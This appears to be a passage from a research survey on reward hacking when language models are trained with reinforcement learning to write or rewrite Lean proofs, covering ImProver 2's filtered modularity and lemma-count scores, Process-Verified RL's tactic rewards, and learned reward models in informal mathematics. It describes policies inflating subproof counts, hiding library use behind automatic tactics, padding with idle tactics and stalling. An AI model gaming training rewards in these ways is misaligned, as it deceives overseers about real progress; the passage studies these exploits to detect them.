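Training puts more pressure on a score than search does, because it changes the policy. *ImProver 2* (Ahuja, Rowney and colleagues, 2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to rewrite proofs that Lean had already accepted. In each round, the model writes several versions of every proof, Lean checks them, and a formula scores them. Training then makes the model more likely to write versions that compile and score well. The formulas count features of a proof's form, and the model learns to change those counts. This is not a test of a critic,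 because the formulas are hand-written rules applied to finished proofs.

One formula measures modularity by counting subproofs, such as intermediate facts that a proof introduces with `have`. A simple count would be easy to inflate, so Ahuja and colleagues filter it. Here is how their rules would apply to facts added to a proof of the running example:

| Added fact | Why it doesn't count |
|---|---|
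| 0 ≤ x·y ∧ x·y ≤ 1 | It restates the goal that it is meant to help prove |
| For every real t, 0 ≤ x·y ∧ x·y ≤ 1 | It only adds an unused variable to that goal |
| A second copy of an earlier fact, under another name | It is a duplicate |
| x ≤ 8, never used afterwards | Nothing else in the proof depends on it |
| (x − y)² ≥ 0, proved with one tactic | Its proof has two steps or fewer |

Before comparing goals, the program removes variable names and unfolds definitions, so renaming doesn't hide a duplicate. A fact counts only if the main proof uses it, directly or through other facts, so a chain of facts that never reaches the main proof adds nothing to the score.

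The filters also discard some useful steps. `nlinarith` needs the fact (x − y)² ≥ 0 as a hint to finish the running example, but the filters discard it because its proof is too short.

Ahuja and colleagues present the filters as a precaution. They explain which kinds of reward hacking the filters should prevent, but when defining the score they give no examples or counts of attempts that the filters caught. Their instructions to the model also forbid creating superficial modularity to maximise a reward. They may have written these safeguards because they had seen the behaviour or because they expected it.

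The training results show no runaway inflation. The average gain in modularity rose from 0.003 subproofs per theorem for the original model to 0.143 after three rounds of training, then fell to 0.096 in the fourth. After three rounds, about 12% of the rewrites improved the score, or one or two extra subproofs for each improved proof. A model that had found an easy way to inflate the count would probably have added more. But these figures use the filtered count, so they can't show what the model would have done without the filters. Comparing the filtered count with the raw number of `have` statements in each round would help.

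One published example does look partly superficial. The theorem is that one system of modal logic is at most as strong as another. The original one-line proof applies a library lemma, which reduces the problem to showing that the first system's axioms are included in the second's, and lets automation check this. The rewritten proof states two facts and combines them:

- If the axioms are included, the theorem holds. The model proves this by applying the same library lemma.
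- The axioms are included.

The second fact is a real part of the argument, and proving it separately may help a reader. The first only repeats a special case of the lemma. Ahuja and colleagues count both facts in a diagram of a nearly identical proof, though one might expect the filter against restated goals to remove the first, which becomes the theorem itself if its assumption is dropped. They acknowledge that the filters let some debatable decompositions through.

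Another of their formulas rewards proofs for naming fewer library lemmas. In one case, the model reduced the count from two to zero by replacing a sequence of named lemmas with a definition to unfold and the automatic tactics `simp` and `aesop`. Ahuja and colleagues point out that such tactics can use many library facts without naming them. The count can therefore fall even if the proof depends on just as much of the library. Over two rounds of training, the average reduction grew from 0.050 to 0.206 names per theorem.

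Whether this is exploitation depends on what the score is for. Ahuja and colleagues want to spare people from remembering lemma names, and the rewrite does that. It would be exploitation if someone used the count to measure how little a proof relies on the library. Either way, it is an observed case of a policy learning to change a surface feature because training rewarded it.

### Rewards for tactics that Lean accepts

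*Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning* also uses fixed rules to compute tactic rewards, but it assigns one to every tactic in an attempt. Each tactic in a successful proof gets a reward of 1, whether or not it contributed anything. If a policy starts the running example with `clear h₃` and then completes the proof, the deletion gets the same reward as `constructor`.

The policy doesn't necessarily gain by adding idle tactics, because the training program doesn't add up the tactic rewards. It subtracts the group's success rate, p, from each reward and applies the result to the first token of that tactic. In a group where half the attempts succeed, a tactic gets +0.50 in a successful proof, −0.55 before the first error in a failed proof, and −0.60 from the error onwards.

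Suppose an idle tactic is equally common in successful and failed attempts, and always comes before any error. Its average credit is

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)(−0.05 − p) = −0.05(1 − p)

or −0.025 when p is one half. A tactic that makes success more likely does better, because it appears more often in successful attempts. Idle tactics can earn the reward, then, but the rule gives them no general advantage over useful ones.

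Stalling is a more plausible exploit. In a failed attempt, an idle tactic gets −0.05, while a risky tactic that causes an error gets −0.10, as does every tactic after it. A policy with no promising tactic could therefore score slightly better by running idle tactics than by trying risky ones.

One experiment bears on this, although it was designed to test how sensitive the method is to penalty size. Changing the penalty for errors from −0.10 to −0.50 multiplies the advantage of a harmless tactic by nine. With 64 attempts per problem, the policy still solved 59.2% of miniF2F. On ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics, its score fell from 19.0% to 18.6%, which is within the variation between runs. If stalling were a serious problem, the larger penalty would probably have hurt performance more.

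Another result suggests that the policy was not exploiting the reward. When it trained on tactic rewards alone, its tactic reward levelled off early, and it solved 56.8% of miniF2F, compared with 56.7% before training. A policy that was exploiting the reward would typically keep earning more of it without proving more theorems.

Proof length stayed stable during training, which is evidence against padding, but the policy could still have replaced useful tactics with idle ones without changing the length. The 15-second limit on checking a proof may also have discouraged padding, so a scheme with a longer limit could behave differently.

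The published proofs contain idle tactics. In a correct proof of a problem from the 1960 International Mathematical Olympiad, the trained policy derives 0 ≤ 1 + 2x as a new hypothesis, although the theorem already includes it. During training, this restatement would have earned the full reward of 1. But the original model restates the same hypothesis in its failed attempt, which also ends with nine repetitions of `assumption` after the tactic meant to finish the proof, so the tactic rewards didn't create the habit, at least in this example. Two proofs are too few to tell whether training made it more or less common. Finding out would require counting such restatements across many proofs from before and after training.

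### Learned rewards in informal mathematics

The clearest observed cases come from outside formal proof, where researchers have trained policies on the scores of learned models. Gao and colleagues describe padded solutions, which are the closest counterpart to idle tactics.

In Tiwari and colleagues' experiment, rephrasing the trained policy's solutions removed 43% of the gain in score. If the rephrased solutions kept the same reasoning, a substantial part of the gain came from wording. The rest isn't necessarily real improvement, since a policy can also exploit scoring errors that survive rephrasing.

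Some of these exploits would not work on a proof-progress critic. If the critic's only input is the tactic state, a policy can change its score only by changing the printed state. Rewording the proof without changing the state has no effect, and neither does repeating a tactic that does nothing. A critic that also receives the tactic history is more like a process reward model, because every extra tactic changes its input.

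In one respect, exploitation might be easier for a policy in Lean. Padding an informal solution can introduce a mistake that the reward model detects, but a reversible edit to a tactic state carries less of this risk because the theorem remains provable.
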